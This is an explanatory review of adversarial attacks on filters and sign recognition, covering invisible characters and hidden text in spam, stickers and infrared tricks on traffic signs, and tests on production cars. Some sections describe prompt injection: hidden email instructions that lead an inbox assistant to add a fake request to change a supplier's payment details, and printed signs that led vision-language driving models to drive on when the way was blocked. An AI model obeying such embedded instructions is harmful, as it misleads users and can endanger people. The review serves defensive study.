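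On the first day, the messages came from 148 finance-themed domains. Their names recombined a few words such as "capital", "boost" and "funding", and the 20 busiest used only 28 different words between them. The busiest domain sent 30,442 messages, or about 2% of the day's total, so blocking any one domain would have achieved little. However, the shared vocabulary let defenders recognise new domains as part of the same campaign.

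The senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform with a good reputation and working authentication, instead of running their own mail servers. The platform replaces the links in its customers' emails with links through its own tracking domains, so most of the messages did not link directly to the senders' domains. About 92% of the mail in two measured weeks came from a single block of 256 internet addresses. Defenders could use that block to group the messages, but not as proof of fraud, because it belonged to the platform. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its checks classified messages the same way with or without the invisible characters, and that it treated heavy use of them as suspicious, but the campaign still sent millions of messages through the platform.

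Layers of Microsoft's filter that did not depend on detecting the character flagged more than 99% of these messages. They used evidence such as the reputation of the sender and links, authentication and text classification. If the same share applied on the busiest day, fewer than about 24,000 messages were left for other checks. The 99% figure comes from Microsoft and concerns its own product. A company with a simpler filter that relied on keywords could have had a very different result.

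Senders may also have aimed the character at neural filters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) found that the programs that split text into tokens for language models almost always keep invisible characters. The effect on a model's answers is less predictable. In *TokSuite* (2025), which compared language models on general tasks, invisible characters lowered relative accuracy by 24% on average in Farsi and had practically no effect in Chinese.

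The senders largely stopped using tag characters after 15 May but continued the campaign. Microsoft did not establish why they stopped. The security company Fortra had documented the campaign months earlier, when the senders were using the name of the US Small Business Administration and had not yet adopted tag characters. Anyone who tracked the campaign only by the rule for tag characters would have dated its start too late and thought it was over in June.

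A rare invisible character can be strong evidence of spam because almost no legitimate sender has a reason to use it. If it appears in 1 of every 100 spam messages and 1 of every 100,000 legitimate ones, finding it multiplies the odds of spam by 1,000, which more than cancels the benefit of disguising a word or two. A more common invisible character, such as the soft hyphen that marks where a long word may break, is weaker evidence because ordinary publishers use it too. But filters are more likely to remove common characters before reading the text, since spammers have used them for years. The sender therefore has to choose between a common character that defenders know how to remove and a rare one that they may have overlooked but can easily recognise once they look for it.

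### Counting salted messages

In July 2026, Barracuda reported more than a million phishing attacks since April that promised expiring rewards, loyalty points or gift cards. The emails came from hacked websites or from domains that resembled real ones, with working DKIM signatures. The emails also contained hidden text, made up of random stories and project notes with many harmless words such as "puppy", "book" and "rhythm". The senders hid this text in several ways at once, in case one failed. Barracuda expects language models to make such campaigns harder to track, because they can write a different story for every email at almost no cost.

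The million messages are only those that Barracuda detected in its own customers' mail. Barracuda did not report how many salted messages got through unnoticed, so we can't calculate how often filters failed. Its total could rise because senders used the technique more, because the company gained customers or because its detection improved. For scale, Microsoft detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails of all kinds between April and June 2026.

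An AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), presents the messages as having exposed users because AI defences failed. But Barracuda had written that senders designed the messages to fool such defences, and its figure was a count of messages its researchers had found.

### Instructions for AI assistants

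Hidden text can also target the assistant that summarises a person's inbox. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) described emails with malicious instructions hidden inside ordinary-looking text, a form of prompt injection. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reports on a later campaign in which senders used the same message to try to deceive both the recipient and the assistant. The recipient got a password-protected attachment, which many filters cannot open. If the recipient ignored it, the hidden instructions could make the assistant describe the email as urgent. In another example, an invoice contained instructions for the assistant to add a false task to its summary, asking an employee to change a supplier's payment details.

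Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The sender's aim differs from that of salting, because the email may already be in the inbox when the assistant reads it. Removing hidden text helps against both, but an assistant also needs to treat everything in an email as information, never as a command. Barracuda recommends that a person approve any payment or change to a supplier's details.

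### Defences against hidden and altered text

The easiest defence is to normalise the text, or convert it to a standard form, before any rule or model processes it. The program deletes invisible characters and can also replace look-alike letters with the ones they imitate. The disguised "funding" becomes "funding" again, and the filter gives it the usual weight. This has to happen before the filter splits the message into tokens, because otherwise the disguised word is broken into pieces.

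Deleting invisible characters everywhere would damage correctly written mail in some languages. Farsi, for example, uses one to control how letters join. Normalising also destroys evidence, since a message with a tag character in every financial word looks ordinary once the characters are gone. Microsoft therefore recommends that filters remove tag characters before matching but also treat their presence as a warning sign. A filter can do both by recording which characters it removes.

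Hidden paragraphs are harder to deal with because they consist of normal words in normal letters. A filter has to work out from the formatting instructions which text will be visible, and there are many ways to write each instruction. In its 2021 report, Microsoft listed eight ways that senders had written a font size of zero. Talos and Barracuda later also found transparent text and text placed outside the visible page.

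A filter can avoid this problem by analysing the email as the recipient will see it. *VBSF* (2025) describes a design that turns each email into an image, extracts the text with optical character recognition (OCR), and passes it to a spam classifier. Hidden stories and invisible characters do not appear in the image, so they never reach the classifier. Microsoft says its own filter can do the same. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) compares the text a filter would extract from an email's source with the text OCR extracts from the image, and treats any difference as a possible sign of concealment. Someone still had to inspect the differences because some came from OCR mistakes.

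Rendering every message as an image takes more computing than reading its source, and the image may not match what every recipient sees. Cisco Talos showed that formatting instructions can display or hide parts of an email depending on the fonts installed on the recipient's device. Those fonts can reveal the device's operating system. A sender could use this method to show one message to a filter and another to a person. Talos presented this as a possibility and did not report a campaign that used it.

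Developers can also train a model on manipulated text to recognise altered words. Google did this with RETVec, a component that converts words into numbers for a classifier. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues explain in *RETVec* (2023) that it encodes up to 16 characters of each word and uses a small neural network to turn them into a list of 256 numbers. To train the network, they took words from 157 languages and made copies with characters inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped. The network learned to give different versions of a word similar numbers, so the classifier receives nearly the same input for a misspelt word as for the correct one.

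RETVec made attacks harder but did not stop them. Bursztein and colleagues tested a news article classifier against three methods of altering characters. The attack success rate averaged 44.8% with RETVec and 71.3% with SentencePiece, a widely used program that splits words into pieces. Training of this kind also does not protect against hidden stories, because their words are spelt correctly.

Google (2023) announced that RETVec had improved Gmail's spam detection by 38% and reduced false alarms by 19.4%. The 38% is the share of the spam missed by the previous model that the new one caught. In the researchers' own test on Google's data, with the filter set to block 0.80% of legitimate mail, the share of all spam caught rose by only about half a percentage point. Together, these figures imply that the old model missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%. For a service as large as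 Gmail this is still a big improvement, since the missed messages are the ones that people receive.

Google has since added other models. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reported that a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malicious software was blocking 20% more spam than before. The public code for Google Research's *RETVec* has been closed to changes since October 2025, with a notice that the project is no longer actively maintained, but Gmail may still use RETVec.

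## How altered traffic signs are misread in experiments

A spam filter receives roughly the characters the sender typed. Someone who alters a traffic sign has less control over what reaches the model, because the car films the sign from different distances and angles and in different light. Researchers have therefore spent much of their work on altered signs looking for changes that still make the model misread the sign under these conditions.

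### From camera frame to sign

A car's camera produces a stream of still images, or frames. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides sign reading into two tasks. A detector finds the signs in a frame and draws a box around each one, and a classifier names the sign in the box. Some systems do this in two steps, while others predict the boxes and names together. The software can then compare several frames before it displays a speed limit or adjusts the car's speed, so an error in one frame may not affect either.

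Many experiments test only the classifier, on photographs already cropped to the sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) explains why this makes an attack easier. In a tight crop, the sign always has about the same size and position, so a sticker always covers about the same pixels. A detector's boxes are less exact, so the sign may sit left of centre in one box and run over the edge of the next, and the sticker has to work in both. A detector can also use the scene around the sign, which the attacker does not control.

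Image resolution also affects how easily an attacker can cause a misreading. The classifiers in the best-known early experiments worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker may have needed to change only a few pixels. YOLO, a popular detector, used an area of at least 64 by 64 pixels for each prediction. As a car approaches a sign, the sign also goes from tiny to large in the camera image within seconds, which gives the car many chances to read it correctly.

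### The founding experiment

The study that made altered stop signs famous is by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They wanted a classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign because of changes that a passer-by would take for wear or graffiti. They assumed a white-box attacker with full access to the model, partly because defenders need to know what the strongest attacker can do. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), searches for the change δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

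λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)]

The last term favours changes that make the classifier give the label the attacker wants, y*, such as "Speed Limit 45". In this term, xᵢ is a photograph of the sign, f is the classifier, and the loss J is small when the classifier gives that label. E is an average over photographs from different distances and angles and in different light, including some that the researchers digitally cropped, brightened or distorted. Tᵢ turns and resizes the change to match the sign in each photograph. Without the average, the search could produce a pattern that works in one photograph but fails from slightly further away.

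M is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros that limits the change to chosen parts of the sign. An attack on a digital image can alter any pixel, but stickers on a sign can't alter the background behind it. The mask also sets the shape of the change, which can be made to look like graffiti. To decide where to place the mask, the researchers first ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. The result showed where the classifier was most sensitive.

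The other two terms favour a faint, printable pattern. ‖M·δ‖ measures the size of the change, and λ sets its weight, so a larger λ gives a fainter pattern. NPS, the non-printability score, is zero if a printer can produce every colour in the pattern, and rises as the colours move away from the printable ones.

Under the worst-case loss, the attacker picks a separate change for each input, as a spammer can for each message. The problem is harder for RP2 because a sticker stays the same as the car approaches. The search has to find one change that works well on average over all the photographs.

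Eykholt and colleagues trained two classifiers. LISA-CNN, a small network, learned the 17 most common of the 47 sign types in a US dataset and labelled 91% of test images correctly. The researchers trained GTSRB-CNN on a German dataset after replacing its stop signs with American ones, and it labelled 95.7% of test images correctly.

The researchers tested three designs on stop signs. One was a full-size poster that looked like a faded stop sign and covered the real one. The other two used stickers, one resembling graffiti and the other abstract art made of black and white blocks. They took still photographs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by tests, they fixed a smartphone to a car and filmed while driving towards the sign on a straight road at up to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet away. They then ran the classifier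 on every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the label they wanted.

| Design | Classifier | Wanted label | Still photographs | Drive-by video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faded poster | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

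LISA-CNN labelled unaltered stop signs correctly in every baseline test, so the stickers and posters caused its errors. But 15 photographs is a small sample, and one more failed attack would lower the success rate by almost 7 percentage points. The graffiti design failed to fool the classifier five times, all at 10 feet or less, where a car should already be stopping.

The researchers also cropped each image by hand to match the photographs they had used in the search. When they cropped less exactly, the black and white stickers produced the intended label in 70% of images for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. The stickers produced a wrong label, intended or not, in 90% of images for LISA-CNN and 100% for GTSRB-CNN, and misreading a stop sign as anything else could be dangerous.

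Eykholt and colleagues did not test detectors, black-box attacks or any production car's own system. The car in the drive-by tests only carried the phone. Later accounts sometimes omitted these limits. For example, MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) described a sticker study by one of the researchers, Dawn Song, as having tricked a self-driving car. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) pointed out that the attack also takes much more effort and skill than putting a bag over the sign.

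RP2 still works on newer classifiers. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of it, and photographed it from four distances of up to 4.6 metres. Four classifiers, two of them transformers, read the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 cases. With the researchers' defence, the same four designs read it correctly in 12. The researchers had built the patches on other models (a transfer attack), so an attack aimed directly at the defended classifiers might do better.

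### The dispute over detectors

Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the original images and videos of the altered stop signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones, a result Lu and colleagues considered too clear to need a significance test. They concluded that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that could fool a detector, though they did not claim that detectors were immune.

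The test could not settle whether a pattern could fool a detector. It showed only that the posters and stickers RP2 had fitted to two particular classifiers did not also fool detectors. A pattern fitted to a detector from the start might work better.

Most of the RP2 team tried this the following year. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted the method to YOLO v2. This detector divides a frame into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 boxes in all. Every box comes with a probability for each kind of object. If even one box gets a high enough probability for "stop sign", the detector has found the sign. The new loss is therefore the highest such probability anywhere in the frame:

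J = max over all boxes of P(stop sign)

In a hiding attack, someone alters a real sign so that the car does not detect it. The attack works when the detector's confidence that the sign is present falls below its threshold. The original RP2 attack only had to change the label the model gave the sign.

Two other changes addressed problems that Lu and colleagues had predicted or that appeared in early trials. The first patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, so the researchers placed and rotated the sign at random during the search. The patterns were also blocky and lost their effect with distance, so the researchers penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, which made the patterns smoother and extended their range.

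The researchers then filmed altered signs while moving towards them from 30 feet away. They ran the same kind of test on Faster R-CNN, although they had designed the patterns only for YOLO v2. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

| Detector | Design | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2 | Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
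| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Two stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

These results contradicted the claim that no such pattern existed, but they also supported part of the objection. The success rate was lower outdoors in every row, and it fell most on the detector the attackers had not designed for. Eykholt and colleagues expected a real system to act on the majority of its predictions. By that standard, both attacks on Faster R-CNN would have failed outdoors. The two stickers also stopped working when part of the sign left the picture, whereas some of the poster's pattern remained in view.

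The team also tried an appearing attack, which makes a car detect a sign that is not there. They put printed stickers on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The team called these results preliminary because they had spent much less time on this attack.

A pattern that defeats one detector may not defeat another model in the same car. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers printed a stop sign with a pattern designed to hide it from a detector, and drove a test vehicle towards it from 50 metres away. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres. A second model, which marks the outline of each object, still found it at both distances, and the researchers used the disagreement to raise an alarm. An attacker who knew about the second model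 could try to fool both, but would need a single printed pattern that worked against both.

### Tape on a speed limit sign

The security company McAfee published the most famous test on a real car in February 2020, after 18 months of work. Its researchers began by testing stop signs on their own classifier, connected to a webcam. They switched to speed limit signs because cars at the time did not use stop signs for braking or other automated functions, while some did use speed limits.

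The researchers designed stickers that made their own classifier misread a 35 mph sign, then showed the sign to two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both had a camera system with the EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver assistance technology. The stickers made the cars display a limit of 85 mph. This was a transfer attack on a system whose workings the researchers could not see. They then removed stickers one at a time to find how few they needed. A strip of black tape about two inches long, extending the middle stroke of the 3, was enough.

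The wrong reading could also affect the car's speed. These Teslas let the driver set the cruise control to the detected speed limit by tapping a lever twice. When the driver did this after a misreading, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. MIT Technology Review reported that both cars "sped up 50 miles per hour", but that figure is the difference between the two limits, not the increase in speed that McAfee described.

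McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye in autumn 2019. Neither planned to fix the existing system, and Tesla acknowledged that the problem would remain in that generation of hardware. According to MIT Technology Review, a Mobileye spokesperson said that a person could also misread the altered sign as 85, and that the company did not consider fooling the camera an attack. They added that the camera was not meant for autonomous driving, and that autonomous cars would also use other sources, such as maps built from many vehicles' data.

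Mobileye's first point is somewhat persuasive, because a longer middle stroke makes a 3 look more like an 8, so this mistake is easier to understand than reading a stop sign as a speed limit. McAfee's report that many people who saw the sign did not notice the tape is anecdotal, not the result of a test with drivers. Maps are a sensible defence, since a car with data on the road's usual limit could have rejected 85, but they did not help the owners of these cars, whose cruise control would accept the number.

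The demonstration used old hardware. CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* notes that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016. McAfee could not fool a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, though its tests were very limited. At the time, the newest Teslas did not appear to read speed limit signs at all. McAfee called its work "highly academic" but pointed out that many cars with the older camera were still on the road.

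*Signs from above*, by the Cyber@BGU research group at Ben-Gurion University, describes a drone that projected a fake speed limit sign onto a building beside a narrow university street. Another Mobileye system, a 630 Pro in a passing Renault Captur, detected the projection as a real sign and indicated to the driver that the limit had risen from 30 to 90 km/h. This system only informs the driver, so the car did not speed up.

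### Less noticeable patterns

Much of the recent work is on making alterations harder for people to notice. Drivers look first at the number or symbol on a sign, so Ji and colleagues put their patches along the edge. They trained a network to produce patches that match the colour and texture of the sign. They assumed white-box access to four sign recognition networks, then tested whether the patches also worked on networks they had not designed them for. They also printed altered signs and photographed them from several distances and angles. The highest success rate was 90%. But they treated sign recognition as a classification problem, so the old objection about detectors applies to their results too.

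Attackers can use image generators to fool a car without altering real signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a text-to-image model to design patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but a car detects as traffic signs. Someone could print such a pattern on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. A false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could make a car brake suddenly in fast traffic.

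An appearing attack of this kind counts as a success only if people do not see a sign. An earlier method based on image generators often left the word "STOP" readable, and 68% of participants in a user study took its patterns for real traffic signs, so a car that did the same would hardly be making a mistake. Ma and colleagues added steps to the search that suppress features such as the readable word and concentrate the pattern on one object.

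They designed the patterns with white-box access to one model, then tested them on other models and on the sign recognition systems of two commercial car brands, whose workings they could not see. The average success rate was 83.3% in physical tests and 97% on the two commercial systems. The 97% figure is striking because Ma and colleagues found that older methods, which adjust individual pixels, fit their patterns too closely to one model and transfer poorly. But that figure covers only two systems and two types of sign. In a separate evaluation of a whole driving system's response, the patterns caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time.

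### Light that people cannot see

A projector or laser can alter a sign from a distance and leaves no trace once the attacker switches it off. Ji and colleagues note that these attacks require costly equipment and suitable lighting. People can also see most of them. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses infrared light, which people cannot see but many camera sensors record as red or purple.

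Their device is a small fan with infrared lights on its blades, which they mounted in front of a sign. If the camera's shutter stays open for at least one rotation, the moving lights appear in the frame as a solid disc or a pattern of segments. With the lights off, the spinning blades are almost transparent and the classifiers made very few mistakes. An attacker could therefore turn the lights on by remote control for one particular car.

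Kühr and colleagues described the attack as black-box because it does not use a model's internal parameters, but the attacker has to know that the car's camera lacks an infrared filter. To find the best position for the device, the researchers ran many simulated images through classifiers and recorded the labels, so in practice an attacker would need access to either the target model's outputs or a similar model to experiment on.

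They tested a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign at distances of 5 to 20 metres, using 12 models in all. In indoor tests with a disc 30 centimetres across, one of the two main classifiers mislabelled the stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance. The speed limit sign was harder to disguise at close range. At 5 metres, the attack worked in 2% to 17% of frames, depending on the classifier and pattern, compared with 77% to 99.5% at 10 metres. A car might therefore not read this sign correctly until the last few metres.

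The attack does not work in bright daylight, because the camera's shutter closes too quickly to record a full rotation. At night, with car headlights on the sign, the attack was usually at least as effective as indoors. Kühr and colleagues used a separate camera module with no infrared filter and did not test a commercial vehicle. They propose adding a filter, among other defences, although some cars use infrared cameras to see better in the dark.

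### Signs that give instructions

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Such a model can handle situations its developers did not foresee, but it can also follow instructions written in the scene. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) showed that a printed sign can work as a prompt injection, much like the hidden instructions in emails to AI assistants, except that the sign's text is in plain view. A conventional sign detector is not vulnerable to this attack because, like a word-counting spam filter, it does not follow instructions.

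The attacker in this study can query the model and see its answers but cannot see its internals. The attacker also knows the standing instructions that the car's developers gave the model. A second language model generates short commands, using the failed ones to improve later attempts. A search then combines the best commands with different colours to find a sign that works in many images of the scene. Colour can decide whether a sign works. In one scene with pedestrians crossing, a sign reading "Proceed" had no effect on the model in one colour scheme but made it drive on in another.

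Burbano and colleagues first added signs digitally to images for DriveLM, a system that prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about the view from six cameras and then selects an action. On images they had not used to design the signs, the attack produced the intended action 81.9% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 2.1% without a sign. With InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate rose only from 33.1% to 51.3%. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which could make them less obvious to some bystanders.

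In a physical test, one small robotic vehicle blocked another's way. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly instructed the blocked vehicle to proceed in 4.3% of cases. This rose to 87.8% with a printed sign on the vehicle in front and 92.5% with one beside the route. InternVL's rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% and 42.1% respectively. In one case, GPT-4o identified that moving forward could cause a collision, but interpreted the words "PROCEED ONWARD" to mean that it was safe. Both models are now old, and the study did not include a production car.

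A car could ignore all text except standard traffic signs, but it would then also ignore a road worker's handwritten warning. Limiting it to instructions from people approved in advance wouldn't work either, because it will meet strangers on any public road. Burbano and colleagues argue that the model has to check whether an instruction makes sense in the situation, so that when something is blocking the way, it ignores a sign telling it to proceed.

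## What altered signs do to cars on sale

Researchers ran most of these experiments on models they had chosen and could inspect or query. The software in a car on sale is closed to outsiders. It shows the driver one result for each sign, or nothing, rather than a label for every frame.

The first tests on production cars each covered one system. McAfee's tape fooled one generation of Mobileye camera. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) designed signs to fool one classifier, tried them on several others, and then drove a real car past them to confirm that they also fooled its built-in sign recognition. Testing a single car can show that an attack is possible, but not how many other cars it would work on.

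### Four cars and thirty combinations

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They tested four car models from the best-selling brands in the United States, and estimated that their tests covered at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold there in 2023. To keep the manufacturers anonymous, they listed five models, including one they had not tested.

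The researchers chose the three published hiding attacks that had already worked in the physical world on models they were not designed for. These were RP2, the method behind the famous altered stop signs, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). The researchers rebuilt each attack on YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which served as surrogates, meaning models that an attacker owns and uses as stand-ins for the target. The signs were a stop sign and a 25 mph limit. Not every car recognised both signs, so there were 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign.

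The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph and watched the car's display. An attack failed if the correct sign appeared. Two of the 30 combinations succeeded all three times and the rest never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Those papers tested the attacks on research models, so the drop reflects both different software and a stricter way of counting success.

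Both successful attacks were against the stop sign function of one car. They worked more reliably there than they typically had on research models, even though the car came from a leading brand. The FTE attack's inventors had also reported success against a commercial car, but Wang and colleagues found that that success did not extend to commercial cars in general.

The university's announcement was more alarming than the results. UC Irvine (2025) wrote that stickers could trick cars into "either seeing nonexistent roadside commands or not seeing actual ones". The tests on the four cars covered only attempts to hide real signs, and most of those attempts failed.

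### Signs that stay in memory

While investigating why the attacks failed, Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory. They showed a car a stop sign for one second, hid it, and waited 60 seconds. The car still had the sign and its position stored, and kept them until it had driven past that position. This is useful in ordinary traffic, where a lorry can block the camera's view of a sign that the driver still has to obey.

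The memory makes it much harder to hide a sign. Suppose a sticker has no effect during the first half of the approach and hides the sign completely during the second half. The attack succeeds in 50% of frames, but it fails on every drive because the car has already stored the sign in the first half. The memory makes an appearing attack easier. If a pattern looks like a sign to the car only in the second half of the approach, the car still stores the false sign, and the attack succeeds on every drive.

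Memory cannot fully explain the low success rate, though. Every attack failed on the car without memory, and the car that missed the stop signs had it. Differences between the cars' detectors probably matter too, but Wang and colleagues could not inspect the detectors.

### From success per frame to success per drive

A simple calculation shows how far apart the two ways of counting can be. Suppose a car has n separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack works at each one with probability p, independently of the others. A hiding attack has to work every time, while an appearing attack has to work only once:

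P(hiding succeeds) = pⁿ

P(appearing succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The second formula comes from the probability that the attack fails every time, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives the results for 20 chances.

| Success at each moment | Hiding attack, whole drive | Appearing attack, whole drive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Practically 0% | 88% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | More than 99.9% |
| 90% | 12% | Practically 100% |
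| 99% | 82% | Practically 100% |

An attacker needs a success rate of about 96.6% at each moment to hide the sign on half of all drives, but only 3.4% to make a false sign appear as often.

The number of chances depends on the car's speed. If the car can detect a sign from d metres away, travels at v metres per second and needs t seconds to store what it detects, it has about d / (v × t) chances. For example, a car that detects signs from 40 metres and stores them in 0.2 seconds has 20 chances at 10 metres per second, or about 22 mph. An attack with a 90% probability of hiding the sign at each chance then succeeds on 12% of drives. At twice that speed, the car has 10 chances and the attack succeeds on 35% of drives. At the 5 mph that Wang and colleagues used, the car has about 90 chances and the attack almost never succeeds.

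In practice, an attack's chances of success in different frames are not independent. Two frames a fraction of a second apart look almost the same, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, an attack works in every frame of a drive or in none, and a 90% success rate per frame is also 90% per drive. An attack can also fail at the same distance every time. The graffiti stickers that Eykholt and colleagues tested failed only at 10 feet or less, but a car that stores signs could use those last few feet to detect the sign on every drive.

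Wang and colleagues proposed measures that account for distance. Instead of a single average, they use the attack's success rate in each segment of the car's approach to the sign. They then use the car's speed and the time it needs to store a sign to work out where detection could occur. A hiding attack has to succeed at all of these points, while an appearing attack has to succeed at only one.

When the researchers applied these measures to published attacks, many earlier claims looked much weaker. The success rate of white-box hiding attacks fell from about 56% to about 7%, and hiding attacks transferred to other models succeeded only about 13% of the time. Some design improvements that had seemed to add more than 20 percentage points added only about one. For one earlier study that proposed both a hiding and an appearing attack, hiding looked easier than appearing under the old measure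 but much harder under the new one. The researchers calculated these figures for cars with a memory and did not test them in further drives.

Older results need the same care. *Rogue Signs* (2018) reports a drive-by test in which researchers filmed altered signs from a car moving at about 10 mph and ran every fifth frame through their own recognition system. Among the frames in which the system detected a sign, it gave the label they wanted in 95.74% for an altered traffic sign and 56.60% for an altered logo. Even with the lower percentage, the logo could succeed on nearly every drive against a car that remembers the signs it detects, because it is an appearing attack.

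Many researchers still test altered signs by counting the images a model labels correctly. In 2026, *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* tested printed bars on a 35 mph sign by counting how many of the same four photographs each of four models labelled correctly. This is a reasonable way to compare classifiers, but it can't show what a car would display after driving the last 50 metres to the sign.

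### How far the results reach

Each combination was driven three times, so the result for any single combination is uncertain. An attack that works half the time will fail all three drives one time in eight. The overall pattern is much more certain, because the 28 unsuccessful combinations add up to 84 failed drives. If each of those attacks had worked even 10% of the time, the chance of 84 failures would be about 1 in 7,000.

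Wang and colleagues also tested under narrow conditions, driving slowly on sunny afternoons with the light within a set range. They reason that low speed gives a car more chances to detect a sign, so hiding attacks might work better at normal speeds. Daytime tests don't cover attacks designed for the dark either. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe reflective patches that are inconspicuous by day and cause misreadings only when a car's headlights shine on them.

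The attacks' inventors also hadn't adapted them to the memory. They had aimed for a high average success rate, which a pattern can achieve while failing badly at one distance. Someone who knew about the memory would instead try to improve the pattern at the distances where it worked worst. Nobody knows how much this would help against the four cars. Because the cars are anonymous, other researchers can't easily repeat the tests on the one that failed or check whether its manufacturer has since fixed the problem.

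The main later evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, whose appearing attack succeeded 97% of the time on average on two commercial car brands. The patterns made the cars display a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" warning. The researchers drove past each pattern ten times on a sunny afternoon while a passenger in the back watched the displays. After each drive they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, because a sign stored from one drive could have counted as a success on the next. The success rate is far higher than 6.67%, which fits the prediction that appearing attacks are easier on cars with a memory. However, the cars and methods also differed, so the two studies don't isolate the effect of memory.

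A single detection may be enough to put a false sign on a car's display, but braking also depends on the sign being detected early enough. Ma and colleagues' pattern caused an unnecessary stop in all ten simulated drives, while three older attacks meant to make a false sign appear never did. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to range. In a physical comparison using one detector, their pattern worked from up to 30 metres away, while one of the older attacks worked only from about 15 metres.

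None of these tests used a driverless taxi. Driverless taxis usually have more sensors and more detailed maps than private cars, but no driver to notice a mistake, so altered signs could be either less or more dangerous for them than for private cars.

### What maps, other sensors and drivers add

A map can counter both types of attack. It can help a car reject an implausible speed limit, and it can record a stop sign at a junction, so that the car slows down even when stickers hide the sign from its camera. But maps go out of date and may omit temporary limits at roadworks, which a car that always follows the map will miss. If the car always follows the camera instead, the map gives no protection. Manufacturers have to choose a rule for when the two disagree, and outsiders seldom know what it is.

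Lidar and radar are not suited to reading a number printed on a flat sign. Lidar uses laser pulses to measure the shape and distance of objects, and radar uses radio waves to measure their distance and speed. Both can still reduce the danger, since a car that misses a stop sign may use them to detect another vehicle crossing in front of it.

Combining sensors also gives attackers a new target. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that adds false lidar readings consistent with the camera image, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the deception. Its inventors tried it on five models that combined the sensors and on lidar alone. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of autonomous vehicles and found that only a few dealt with combined sensors. They also criticised the lack of real-world testing, although their own demonstration of an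 attack on combined sensors was a simulation.

In most private cars, the driver is the last check on a misread sign. Menon (2026), in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs*, explains that the system reads a sign and shows it to the driver on a display. If stickers on a stop sign keep it from appearing there, an attentive driver can still stop, because people can still read the sign itself.

Appearing attacks rely on patterns that cars recognise as signs but people often don't. When Ma and colleagues surveyed 121 people, 21% thought the patterns contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign. In a second test, the researchers removed one feature at a time from the description they used to generate stop sign patterns. Without the text, only 19% of people recognised a stop sign, but the model still detected one in 82% of images. A driver would therefore often see no reason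 for the warning on the display. The driver can ignore the display if it only shows a wrong number, but has very little time to react if the car brakes by itself.

### Misreadings without an attacker

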